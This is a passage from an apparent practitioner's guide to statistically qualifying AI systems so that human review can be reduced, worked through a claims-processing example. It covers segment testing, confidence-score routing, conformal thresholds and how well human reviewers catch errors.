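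Whether to correct at all depends on what the firm wants to avoid. If it could tolerate one false pass among 20 segments, it could accept a 5% risk on each. That 5% is the chance that a bad segment passes, which may be very different from the share of passes that are false. Suppose a firm tests 100 segments with the 149-form test, and 90 of them are just below the floor while ten have an accuracy of 99.5%. On average, 4.5 of the bad segments and 4.7 of the good ones will pass, so nearly half the passes will be false.

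In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) examines the same problem in choosing which versions of a model to release. If there are 100 flawed versions for every good one, and 99% of released versions should be good, the pass rate for flawed versions must be at most one ten-thousandth of the pass rate for good ones.

Pollanen also calculates that if a version must pass every one of 20 independent tests, a good version that passes each test 95% of the time will be accepted only 36% of the time. Accepting versions that pass most of the tests would keep more of the good ones, but Pollanen limits this to tests that all measure the same thing. A version must still pass the test for any requirement that is essential in its own right. The claims firm can avoid the problem by deciding on each segment separately, so that a failure on handwriting doesn't affect the decision on typed forms.

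### Pooling similar segments

Testing small segments together supports a higher accuracy figure for the group than for each segment. Suppose the firm has ten regional offices and tests 30 forms from each. If there are no errors in any of the 300 forms, the results support an accuracy of 99% for all ten offices together but only about 90% for any one office.

The pooled result applies to each office only if the system is about equally accurate on forms from all of them. Suppose it reads forms from nine offices perfectly but only 95% of those from the tenth, where the scanner is faulty. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, and a pooled test of 300 forms with a floor of 98% allows at most one error. The system would pass about 55% of the time, and forms from the tenth office would then go out unchecked with an error rate of 5%.

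Pooling is therefore reasonable when the firm has a practical reason to expect similar results, such as identical forms and scanners. Similar scores on 30 forms from each segment are a weak reason, because samples that small can hide large differences. *Mixed models* are a compromise: they estimate each segment separately but pull the estimates for small segments towards the average. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies such models to benchmark results. The drawback for decisions about review is that a small segment with an unusual fault will look better than it is.

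Using test results to choose which segments to merge also works poorly. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, merging segments based on their true error rates allowed an extra 15.7% of traffic to qualify, compared with making the groups similar in size. The gain fell to 0.5% when the error rates had to be estimated from limited data. Some merged groups also made no practical sense. Requiring merges to fit the meaning of the categories reduced the traffic that qualified by 17 to 25 percentage points in one dataset. Priye and colleagues advise keeping legally defined or fairness-sensitive groups separate, or specifying in advance which merges are allowed.

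### What makes the count wrong

All these numbers hold only if the system is fixed before the test and the test forms are a new random sample. Developers who try ten settings on the qualification set and keep the best one violate the first condition. If all ten versions were just below the floor and their errors were unrelated, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. Versions of the same system tend to misread the same forms, so the real risk would be lower, but still above 5%. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that choosing a model on a held-out set and reporting its score on that set is known to inflate the result.

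Retesting until the system passes has a similar effect, even with new forms each time. A segment just below the floor has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. deVadoss simulated systems that applied for certification 24 times, with some versions failing at exactly the 5% limit. When every test had the same 5% risk of certifying an unacceptable version, at least one was certified in 23% of the simulated histories. Halving the permitted risk with each test reduced this to 1%, but it also reduced the share of acceptable versions that passed from 94% to 21%.

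Halving is practical if the firm expects only a few attempts. It could allow a risk of 2.5% on the first test, 1.25% on the second and 0.625% on the third. These tests would require 183, 217 and 252 error-free forms, respectively. After three failures, the firm would do better to improve the system than to keep testing.

A tester may also want to extend a test that is going badly. Suppose 149 forms produce one error, so the tester continues to 236, and after a second error to 313. Each of these tests is valid if the firm chooses it in advance, but moving from one to the next raises the risk of a false pass from 5% to about 9%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that the tester needs a sequential method if the results determine when a test stops. Such methods divide the permitted risk among the planned checks of the data. *Evidence-Governed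 Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes a simpler approach and freezes each new version of an agent before collecting a fresh sample for it.

Reusing one test set is more dangerous, because developers can adapt the system to what earlier results revealed. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by having a language model repeatedly modify a program that classifies types of forest. They compared methods for deciding which changes to adopt, each of which reused the same test set over 200 rounds. When checked on a separate set of 50,000 examples, up to 20.7% of the changes a method adopted brought no real improvement. Their own method reduced this to zero by revealing only which change, if any, had passed, and by requiring stronger evidence as the rounds went on. Its final performance was within 0.04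 percentage points of the best alternative. A firm that receives 10,000 new forms a month can more easily draw a new qualification set.

The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Running the system five times on the same 30 forms doesn't produce 150 independent cases, because a hard-to-read form will usually be misread every time. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times. Treating each model's 495 runs as separate cases made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For the typical model, even unlimited repetition could have narrowed a correct interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times to measure how much the results vary, and spending the rest of the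 budget on new problems.

Forms from the same customer can be alike in the same way, since one person's handwriting or one broker's template may cause the same error repeatedly. A common approximation for the number of independent cases is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

n is the number of forms, m is the number from each customer, and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster by customer, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Suppose the firm tests 150 handwritten forms, ten from each of 15 brokers, and ρ is 0.2. The effective sample is 150 / 2.8, or about 54 forms, which is too few to establish a floor of 95% even if the test finds no errors.

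The loss can be much larger. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and calculated that they were worth about 1,716 independent ones. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a test set of 17,942 rows built from nine sentences, and its acceptance rule counts distinct sentences instead of rows. The claims firm could similarly take one form from each customer. If one customer sends a large share of the forms, treating that customer as a separate segment makes more sense.

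### Segments too small to test

Some segments will never supply enough forms. If 20 forms a month arrive in an unusual layout, collecting 149 would take more than seven months and collecting 313 nearly 16. The forms count together only if the system stays the same throughout, and Lonkar treats any change to the model, its instructions or the image processing as a new version that has to qualify again. If a supplier updates its model twice a year, the firm might never finish the test.

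The test would also be poor value. At 99.5% accuracy, ending review would save £0.60 a form, or £12 a month for the segment. The reference answers for 313 forms would cost about £500, so the firm would need around three and a half years to recover the money.

The sensible default is to keep checking every form, which costs £16 a month. If the segment grows, the firm can test it then. The firm can also test the segment as part of a larger group, but only if it has good reason to expect the same accuracy in both and chooses the grouping before seeing the results.

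Reports should list a segment with too few test cases as untested instead of giving its measured accuracy. Nine correct forms out of ten would appear as 90%, although the true accuracy could be as low as 61%. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which studies fairness across small groups of people, uses the term "resolution limit" for the point where statistical uncertainty exceeds the difference being measured. Under the *KinyaMed* rule, a group with too few distinct sentences for its threshold gets no verdict.

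## Using confidence scores to decide which outputs skip review

The claims firm can't exempt scanned forms as a group from review, because the system reads only 97% of them correctly and the required minimum is 98%. Yet clerks who check all 1,500 scanned forms each month find nothing to correct on about 1,455 of them. A confidence score is meant to identify the doubtful forms so that clerks can check only those.

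The system reads a form and attaches a confidence score to its reading. Another program compares the score with a threshold the firm set in advance. If the score reaches the threshold, the reading goes into the firm's records without review. If the score is lower or missing, the form goes to a clerk.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95, clerks catch 80% of the errors they see, and a month's forms divide like this:

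| | Forms | Errors by the system | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,000 | 44 | 44 |
| Sent to clerks | 1,000 | 141 | 28 |
| All forms | 10,000 | 185 | 72 |

Coverage is 90%, and the error rate among accepted forms is 44 / 9,000, or 0.49%. The reliability formula, R = c × a + (1 − c) × h, then gives the share of all forms that end up correct:

R = 0.90 × 99.51% + 0.10 × 97.18% = 99.28%

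If clerks checked every form, R would be 99.63%. Compared with that, the firm lets through about 35 more errors a month, which cost it £1,760, but saves £7,200 of clerks' time.

The success rate of review, h, is 97.18% here but would be 99.63% under full review. The clerks are just as careful, but they now see mostly difficult forms, so they have more errors to miss. A firm that measures h on ordinary forms will overestimate R.

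Forms that score just above the threshold can also have a high error rate even when the average for all accepted forms is low. If 600 of the accepted forms score between 0.95 and 0.96 and contain 24 of the 44 errors, their error rate is 4%, twice the firm's break-even rate, so the firm should raise the threshold to 0.96 even though the accepted forms as a whole easily meet the floor.

### Calibration and ranking

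Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the outputs are correct, so that outputs scored 90% are correct 90% of the time. To check this, a tester sorts outputs with known answers into bands by score and compares each band's average score with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each band, is the *expected calibration error*.

Routing depends more on *ranking*, or how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones, than on calibration. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the same AUC used in the chest X-ray studies, but here it compares correct and wrong outputs instead of sick and healthy patients. If every claim form had a score of 0.9815, the scores would be perfectly calibrated overall but wouldn't help clerks choose which forms to check.

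Badly calibrated scores can still be useful for routing. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, tested a small model that sorts requests to a digital assistant by intent, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather. The model was right more than 90% of the time, but its scores were mostly between 0.15 and 0.65, and its expected calibration error was 0.515. Rescaling the scores reduced the calibration error to 0.040. Even with the original scores, Basu could accept 59% of requests while keeping accepted mistakes below 2% of all requests.

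Calibration matters when a team picks a threshold without testing it. The insurance prototype in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) has a default threshold of 0.7. Even if its scores were perfectly calibrated, 30% of the outputs scored at 0.7 would be wrong.

Confidence scores that rank outputs well cannot make up for a weak model. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes a hospital triage model that was right in only 35% of cases. A confidence threshold of 0.6 raised accuracy among accepted cases to 86%, but only 8% of cases were accepted. At a threshold of 0.95, accuracy was 98.6%, with 0.9% of cases accepted.

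The accuracy of accepted outputs also can't exceed the system's overall accuracy divided by the share of outputs accepted, because the accepted outputs can't include more correct ones than the system produced. Buyers can use this limit to check published figures. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), which presents a scoring system for data extracted from documents, reports 73.3% accuracy before routing and 99.1% on the 80% of outputs with the highest scores. But if overall accuracy is 73.3%, accuracy on 80% of the outputs can be at most 91.6% (73.3 / 80), so the two figures can't come from the same set of outputs.

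### Where the scores come from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the answer is only more text, because a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. In some tests reported in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Some replies contained no score that a program could read.

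Models also tend to give the same few round numbers as confidence scores. In the clinical-audit study by Chatrath and colleagues, Google's Gemini models gave a score of 100% on up to 73% of cases, and no threshold can separate outputs with the same score.

Another source of confidence scores is the probability that a language model calculates for each token, or small piece of text, as it writes. One misread digit makes a whole field wrong, so the lowest token probability in the field is a natural score. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model*, this score had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, while the probability of the first token worked much worse. On one task, a threshold of 0.99 accepted 2,702 pages, and only 19 of them were wrong.

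Token probabilities can fail on bad scans, where the firm most needs them. According to *Beyond Logprobs*, a model can assign high probabilities to text it produced from an unreadable page. Its system therefore also uses signals from the document itself, such as the confidence scores from separate character-recognition software. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that training models to follow instructions can worsen the calibration of token probabilities.

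A firm can also run the system several times and use the share of matching answers as the score. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of financial documents, tests this with five runs per document. The method multiplies the running cost, and a system that misreads a smudged 7 as a 1 every time still gets a perfect score.

Studies disagree about which source of confidence scores is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how researchers compare the sources, even when the answers are the same. The best source can also depend on the segment. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English. In African languages, both were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. The claims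 firm therefore has to test any score on its own forms, one segment at a time.

### The READY study

The clinical-audit study by Chatrath and colleagues, published in September 2026, is the most detailed test of routing. They split the 750 cases randomly in half. They used one half to find the threshold that would send the fewest cases to people while meeting the target, and the other to check whether the lower confidence bound on R reached 76%. Nobody reviewed the cases assigned to people, so the calculation assumed that review would succeed 90% of the time.

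| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Sent to people | Measured R | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

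Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence scores were better at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones. Judging from the figures, about 84% of its accepted verdicts were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and ranking quality were almost unrelated.

GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.5 in both accuracy and AUROC but did not qualify. Its measured reliability was just above the target, but the lower bound was well below it. Better reviewers could not have made it qualify, because people would have reviewed only 10.9% of its cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and none of them worked as a threshold. It qualified only when every case went to human review, so its 90% reliability is the assumed success rate of that review.

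Coarse scores also make the review percentages hard to compare. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 both ended up well above the 76% target, so neither model's review percentage is the lowest that could have met it. When Chatrath and colleagues looked for the least review that gave a measured reliability of 80%, the gap between the models was wider, at 12.0% for Sonnet 5 and 29.3% for GPT-5.4.

A threshold that only just meets the target on one set of cases often does so by chance and fails on the next set. The study therefore aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing each threshold. Across 31 targets and 16 systems, this margin raised the share of policies that qualified from 46% to 95%, but it also sent more cases to human review. GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, which would have raised its review share to 32.0%.

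The results depend heavily on the assumed success of review.

| Assumed success of review | Average share sent to people | Sonnet 5 at the 76% target | GPT-5.4 at the 76% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 53.0% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 44.6% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 38.9% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The average covers all 31 targets and 16 systems. If review never failed, the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 would shrink from 9.6 points to 1.6, so an organisation has to measure how often its reviewers succeed before it can compare models this way. Counting a verdict only if the agent had also followed an acceptable process raised the average share sent to people at 90% review success from 53.0% to 69.8%.

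Scale AI, where most of the researchers work, sells data and evaluation services to businesses and so benefits if buyers decide that benchmark scores are not enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the study, so its comparison of particular models is dated. Other organisations can still use its procedure.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A five-point margin is a rule of thumb. *Conformal methods* replace it with a calculation that gives a statistical guarantee. They need only scores and a set of cases with known answers, and the guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated. If the scores are useless, few or no outputs will qualify for acceptance.

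The best-known version, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. In Basu's test with eight intents, sets meant to include the right intent 90% of the time contained 1.67 intents on average. A set of answers is little help to a firm that has to pay a single amount. *Conformal risk control* can instead set a threshold for accepting single answers, so that the expected rate of a particular error stays below a limit. A related method, *Learn-then-Test*, keeps the error rate below the limit with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

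With Learn-then-Test, the firm lists the thresholds it might use. For each one, it counts the labelled forms that the threshold would accept and the errors among them, then calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate. It rejects any threshold whose bound exceeds the limit and picks the remaining threshold with the highest coverage. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one with too high an error rate will pass by chance, so a common version applies the Bonferroni correction to each bound.

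In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tested a program that could silence an alarm, keep it or leave the decision to a person. They used 5,037 alarms from intensive-care monitors that warned of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. About 71% of the alarms were false. They required that at most 5% of the silenced alarms be genuine.

| How they chose the threshold | Runs that broke the 5% limit on new data | False alarms silenced |
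|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 10 of 15 | 82.8% |
| Confidence bound, no correction | 3 of 14 | 71.7% |
| Confidence bound with correction | 0 of 14 | 57.3% |

Because of the correction, testing more candidate thresholds requires more labelled cases. Syed and Yasaei estimate that they would need about 2,000 labelled alarms to find an acceptable threshold in every run when testing 59 candidates, and about 4,000 when testing 885. A short list is better when labelled cases are scarce.

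Similar-sounding guarantees can limit different error rates. Basu limits the errors the system accepts as a share of all requests, while Syed and Yasaei limit genuine alarms as a share of all silenced alarms. If the claims firm accepted 50 of its 500 handwritten forms and ten were wrong, the errors would be 2% of all handwritten forms but 20% of the accepted ones. The firm's floor applies to accepted forms, so its guarantee must limit the error rate among those forms.

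All these methods assume that future cases and tested cases are drawn at random from the same pool. If a broker changes its scanner or a supplier updates the model, the guarantee no longer applies, and the change may not show up in the scores. The methods can allow for some change, but this lowers coverage. In one of Basu's comparisons, allowing for a drift of one percentage point in the error rate reduced coverage from 73.8% to 62.7%.

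### When one threshold fails a segment

Even when the assumption holds, a guarantee for all cases together does not apply to each segment separately. In the alarm study, about 6% of cases had no usable pulse signal. In this group, 16 of the 213 alarms that the program silenced were genuine, or 7.5%. When all the signals were present, 180 of the 6,133 silenced alarms were genuine, or 2.9%. The overall error rate stayed below 5% throughout, as guaranteed.

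Sixteen is a small number, and the same alarms can appear more than once because the counts combine three rounds of training and testing. The small group exceeded the limit in two of the three rounds. Syed and Yasaei point out that the program could be set not to silence alarms in this group, which would have little downside because the group is small.

The passes in the READY study also applied to all cases combined. The results by verdict, averaged over the 16 systems, give reason for caution.

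| Agent's verdict | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| No | 65.7% | 89.1% |
| Not enough data | 54.4% | 83.9% |
| Medically ambiguous | 33.6% | 79.7% |

The agents were almost as confident in their "no" verdicts as in their "yes" verdicts, but the "no" verdicts were wrong more than twice as often. Chatrath and colleagues defend their single threshold by pointing out that the scores still ranked cases within each type of verdict, but that doesn't make a score of 90% equally trustworthy for "yes" and "no". They also tried sending all undecided verdicts to human reviewers, whatever the score, and using a threshold only for "yes" and "no". This reduced the average share of cases needing review from 53.0% to 48.9%, and they accept that a rule using both the verdict and the score would do better still.

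The same problem appears when the claims firm divides its 9,000 accepted forms by segment.

| Segment | Accepted forms | Errors among them | Accuracy of accepted forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 7,600 | 15 | 99.8% |
| Scanned | 1,200 | 9 | 99.25% |
| Handwritten | 200 | 20 | 90% |
| All forms | 9,000 | 44 | 99.5% |

The threshold works well for scanned forms, but one in ten accepted handwritten forms is wrong. Sending all 200 accepted handwritten forms to clerks would cost £160 and prevent losses of £800.

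A report on routing should give both coverage and error rate for each segment. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) explains that a group's error rate can look low simply because the system answered very few of its cases. That study gives no error rate for groups with fewer than 25 answered cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that holding back uncertain cases can widen the accuracy gap between groups and even reduce accuracy for the group that already had the worst results. This can happen if the system is most confident about its mistakes in that group.

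### A threshold for each segment

The claims firm could instead set a separate threshold for each segment, keeping 0.95 for scanned forms and looking for a higher one for handwriting. Typed forms meet the floor without any threshold, but checking the 400 that score below 0.95 is still worthwhile because they contain 25 of the segment's 40 errors.

Fields may need different thresholds as well. *Beyond Logprobs* found that scores were well calibrated for numbers but too high for free text. In the study of Bengali land records, owner details reached the 0.99 threshold on only 0.6% of pages, so requiring every field on a page to reach it would have sent nearly all pages to full review. For the numeric fields alone, the same threshold accepted 51.1% of pages, with 98.9% accuracy.

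Each threshold needs its own test, and only accepted forms count towards it. If the firm tests 600 accepted scanned forms and allows six errors, a group with a true accuracy of 99.25% has about an 83% chance of passing the test for the 98% floor. If the threshold accepts 80% of scanned forms, the test takes 750 of them and about £1,200 of reference answers. Routing scanned forms would save about £600 a month after the cost of the extra errors, so the test would pay for itself in two months. Handwritten forms are harder to test. If a threshold accepted only one in ten, the firm would need 1,490 of them, about three months' supply, to get the minimum of 149 accepted forms. It would also need separate labelled forms to choose the threshold.

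Basu ran into this shortage when trying to guarantee, with 90% confidence, an error rate of at most 10% for each of the eight intents separately. Only calendar requests, with 167 labelled cases, got a guarantee, and it covered 60.7% of them. The other seven intents had between 32 and 78 cases each, and Basu uses a general-purpose formula to estimate that each would need about 120. Under the exact binomial method, 22 cases with no accepted errors would be enough for the same limit and confidence, so some of the seven may have failed partly because the formula was too conservative.

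One compromise is to use a broader group's threshold when a segment has too few cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this on science questions grouped by difficulty. Violations of the error limit fell from 9–11% to zero, but the share of questions the system answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold for all questions.

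Separate thresholds can even make matters worse if a segment is very small. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Each forecast was a range that should contain the patient's true measurements at a chosen rate, such as 95%. They compared ranges based on all patients with ranges based only on the patient's own group. In 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, forecasting model and target rate, at least one of the two methods fell short of that rate.

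Prediction ranges based on all patients were too narrow for people with more severe dementia, whose measurements were harder to predict. In one test they contained the true values 87.5% of the time instead of 95%, and more data would not have closed that gap. Ranges based on a single group were unreliable when the group was small. For people with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, they contained the true values only 58% of the time.

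With so few patients, the strict conformal method would have given an infinitely wide range, which is useless to a doctor, so Zhong and colleagues used the largest error seen so far instead. The claims firm, however, can use the practical equivalent of an infinitely wide range, which is to send every form in a small segment to a clerk.

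## How many errors human reviewers catch

So far, the claims firm's clerks have caught 80% of the errors they saw and have never changed a correct reading. Real clerks sometimes "correct" a reading that was right, because they misread the form or mistype the new value. When the firm ends review, it loses the corrections clerks would have made but also avoids the errors they would have introduced. The effect of review on accuracy is

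change in accuracy = e × q − (1 − e) × s

where e is the system's error rate, q is the *catch rate*, or the share of wrong outputs that reviewers put right, and s is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change.

The system misreads 5 of every 1,000 typed forms. Clerks who catch 80% of errors fix 4 of them, which raises accuracy from 99.5% to 99.9% if they leave the correct readings alone. If they also wrongly change 0.5% of the 995 correct readings, they introduce about 5 new errors. The firm has then spent £800 on checking and has about 6 errors instead of 5.

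| Per 1,000 forms | Errors by the system | Errors fixed | Correct readings spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 5 | 4 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Scanned | 30 | 24 | 5 | 98.9% |
| Handwritten | 200 | 160 | 4 | 95.6% |

At these rates, review improves accuracy only if the system's error rate is above s / (q + s), or about 0.62%. If a spoiled reading also costs £50, the firm's break-even error rate rises from 2% to about 2.6%. Scanned forms are therefore still worth checking.

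Many calculations assume a catch rate. Chatrath and colleagues assume that review succeeds 90% of the time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged by AI, and also tests 60% and 100%. Experiments suggest that this range may be too narrow.

### Accepting a wrong answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount signs that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that it also affects people who work with AI, including in medical diagnosis, but notes that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

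Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how many errors people catch in work much like the claims firm's. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures, and either four or seven of the ten were wrong. Workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know those rules, and 79% of workers rejected it.

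The claims firm's clerks may therefore be good at spotting a misread digit but much worse at noticing that the system copied the date of the letter instead of the date of the accident. A single catch rate for all errors would hide this difference.

Workers who had to type in the right value made fewer corrections than those who only had to mark a figure as wrong, missing more errors but also spoiling fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct the rejected ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, though it was only £0.75. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to automation bias.

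*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

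Training in AI use does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The averages cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 23 percentage points.

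*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 doctors worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models' assessments. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. The added information may have made the doctors more careful, but the ratings also showed them which recommendations to doubt, so the result depends partly on how good the other models were.

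*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, a pilot at NYU Langone Health in which junior doctors edited summaries of patients' hospital stays. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, they changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of those written by doctors, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. The claims firm should therefore not assume that the system has improved if its clerks start making fewer corrections.

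### Rejecting a correct answer

People also reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The rate of following wrong AI advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

Reviewers who reject correct outputs can reduce accuracy a lot when the system is better at the task than they are. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful with help from a model that was 90% accurate. They were right only 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by always accepting the model's answer. People are known to be poor at detecting lies, and a clerk comparing a number with a form should do far better. But on typed forms, wrongly changing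 one correct reading in 200 is enough to cancel the benefit of review.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The evidence comes mainly from research on visual search, the kind of work that airport screeners and radiologists do. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched for something that was present either about half the time or at most 30% of the time. They cite experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share people missed from 10% to 30–40%. People could still tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but they were much more willing to answer that nothing was there. Professionals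 showed no reliable advantage over novices. The effect was stronger when people learned after every answer whether they were right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. Looking for a weapon in a bag is also a different task from comparing two dates. The task in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* is closer to checking an AI system. People searched for target letters with the help of a simulated model that drew boxes around them. When the boxes were more accurate, people worked faster and did better overall, but they were more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter.

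The claims firm's clerks may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors on typed forms, where one in 200 is wrong, than on handwritten forms, where one in five is. If they caught 60% of the errors on typed forms rather than 80%, they would fix 3 errors per 1,000 forms instead of 4.

When clerks receive only doubtful forms, a larger share of the forms they review contain errors. In the earlier routing example, the share was about one in seven. This should help keep clerks alert, but the forms are also harder. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), help from a model on 122 items where it had low confidence raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but brought no significant gain when it was wrong. The firm therefore can't assume that the catch rate it measured under full review will stay the same, and should measure it again whenever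 the review level changes.

Reviewers also have less reason to make an effort as the system improves. On typed forms, records are 99.9% accurate if a clerk catches 80% of the errors and 99.5% accurate if the clerk approves everything unread, a difference a manager would struggle to notice. On handwritten forms, the figures would be 96% and 80%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, keeping reviewers attentive becomes ever more expensive as the AI gets better.

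### People and AI together, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. *AutoAnalysis*, published by the same researchers in 2026, covers experiments with generative AI and hardly overlaps with the first set. Both papers express differences in performance in standard deviations to allow comparison across tasks.

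| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The last figure for 2026 is based on only 171 results because most of the newer experiments did not test the AI alone.

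In the 2024 analysis, when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

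As a simple first check, the claims firm can measure how accurately its clerks read each type of form without help. If they read nearly all handwritten forms correctly, they should improve on a system that reads 80% of them correctly. On typed forms, they may be no more accurate than the system.

The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, too few to show a clear effect. The 2026 finding offers some support for sending clerks the forms that the system reads badly instead of having them repeat all its work, but it is only an association, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments in both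 analyses, so neither average can replace measuring how well the firm's own clerks perform.

### Measuring an organisation's own reviewers

The firm can measure the catch rate by planting errors. It takes forms with known answers, puts a wrong value into some of the readings and mixes the forms into the clerks' normal work. It then counts how many of the errors the clerks correct, and removes the planted forms before they reach the payment records.

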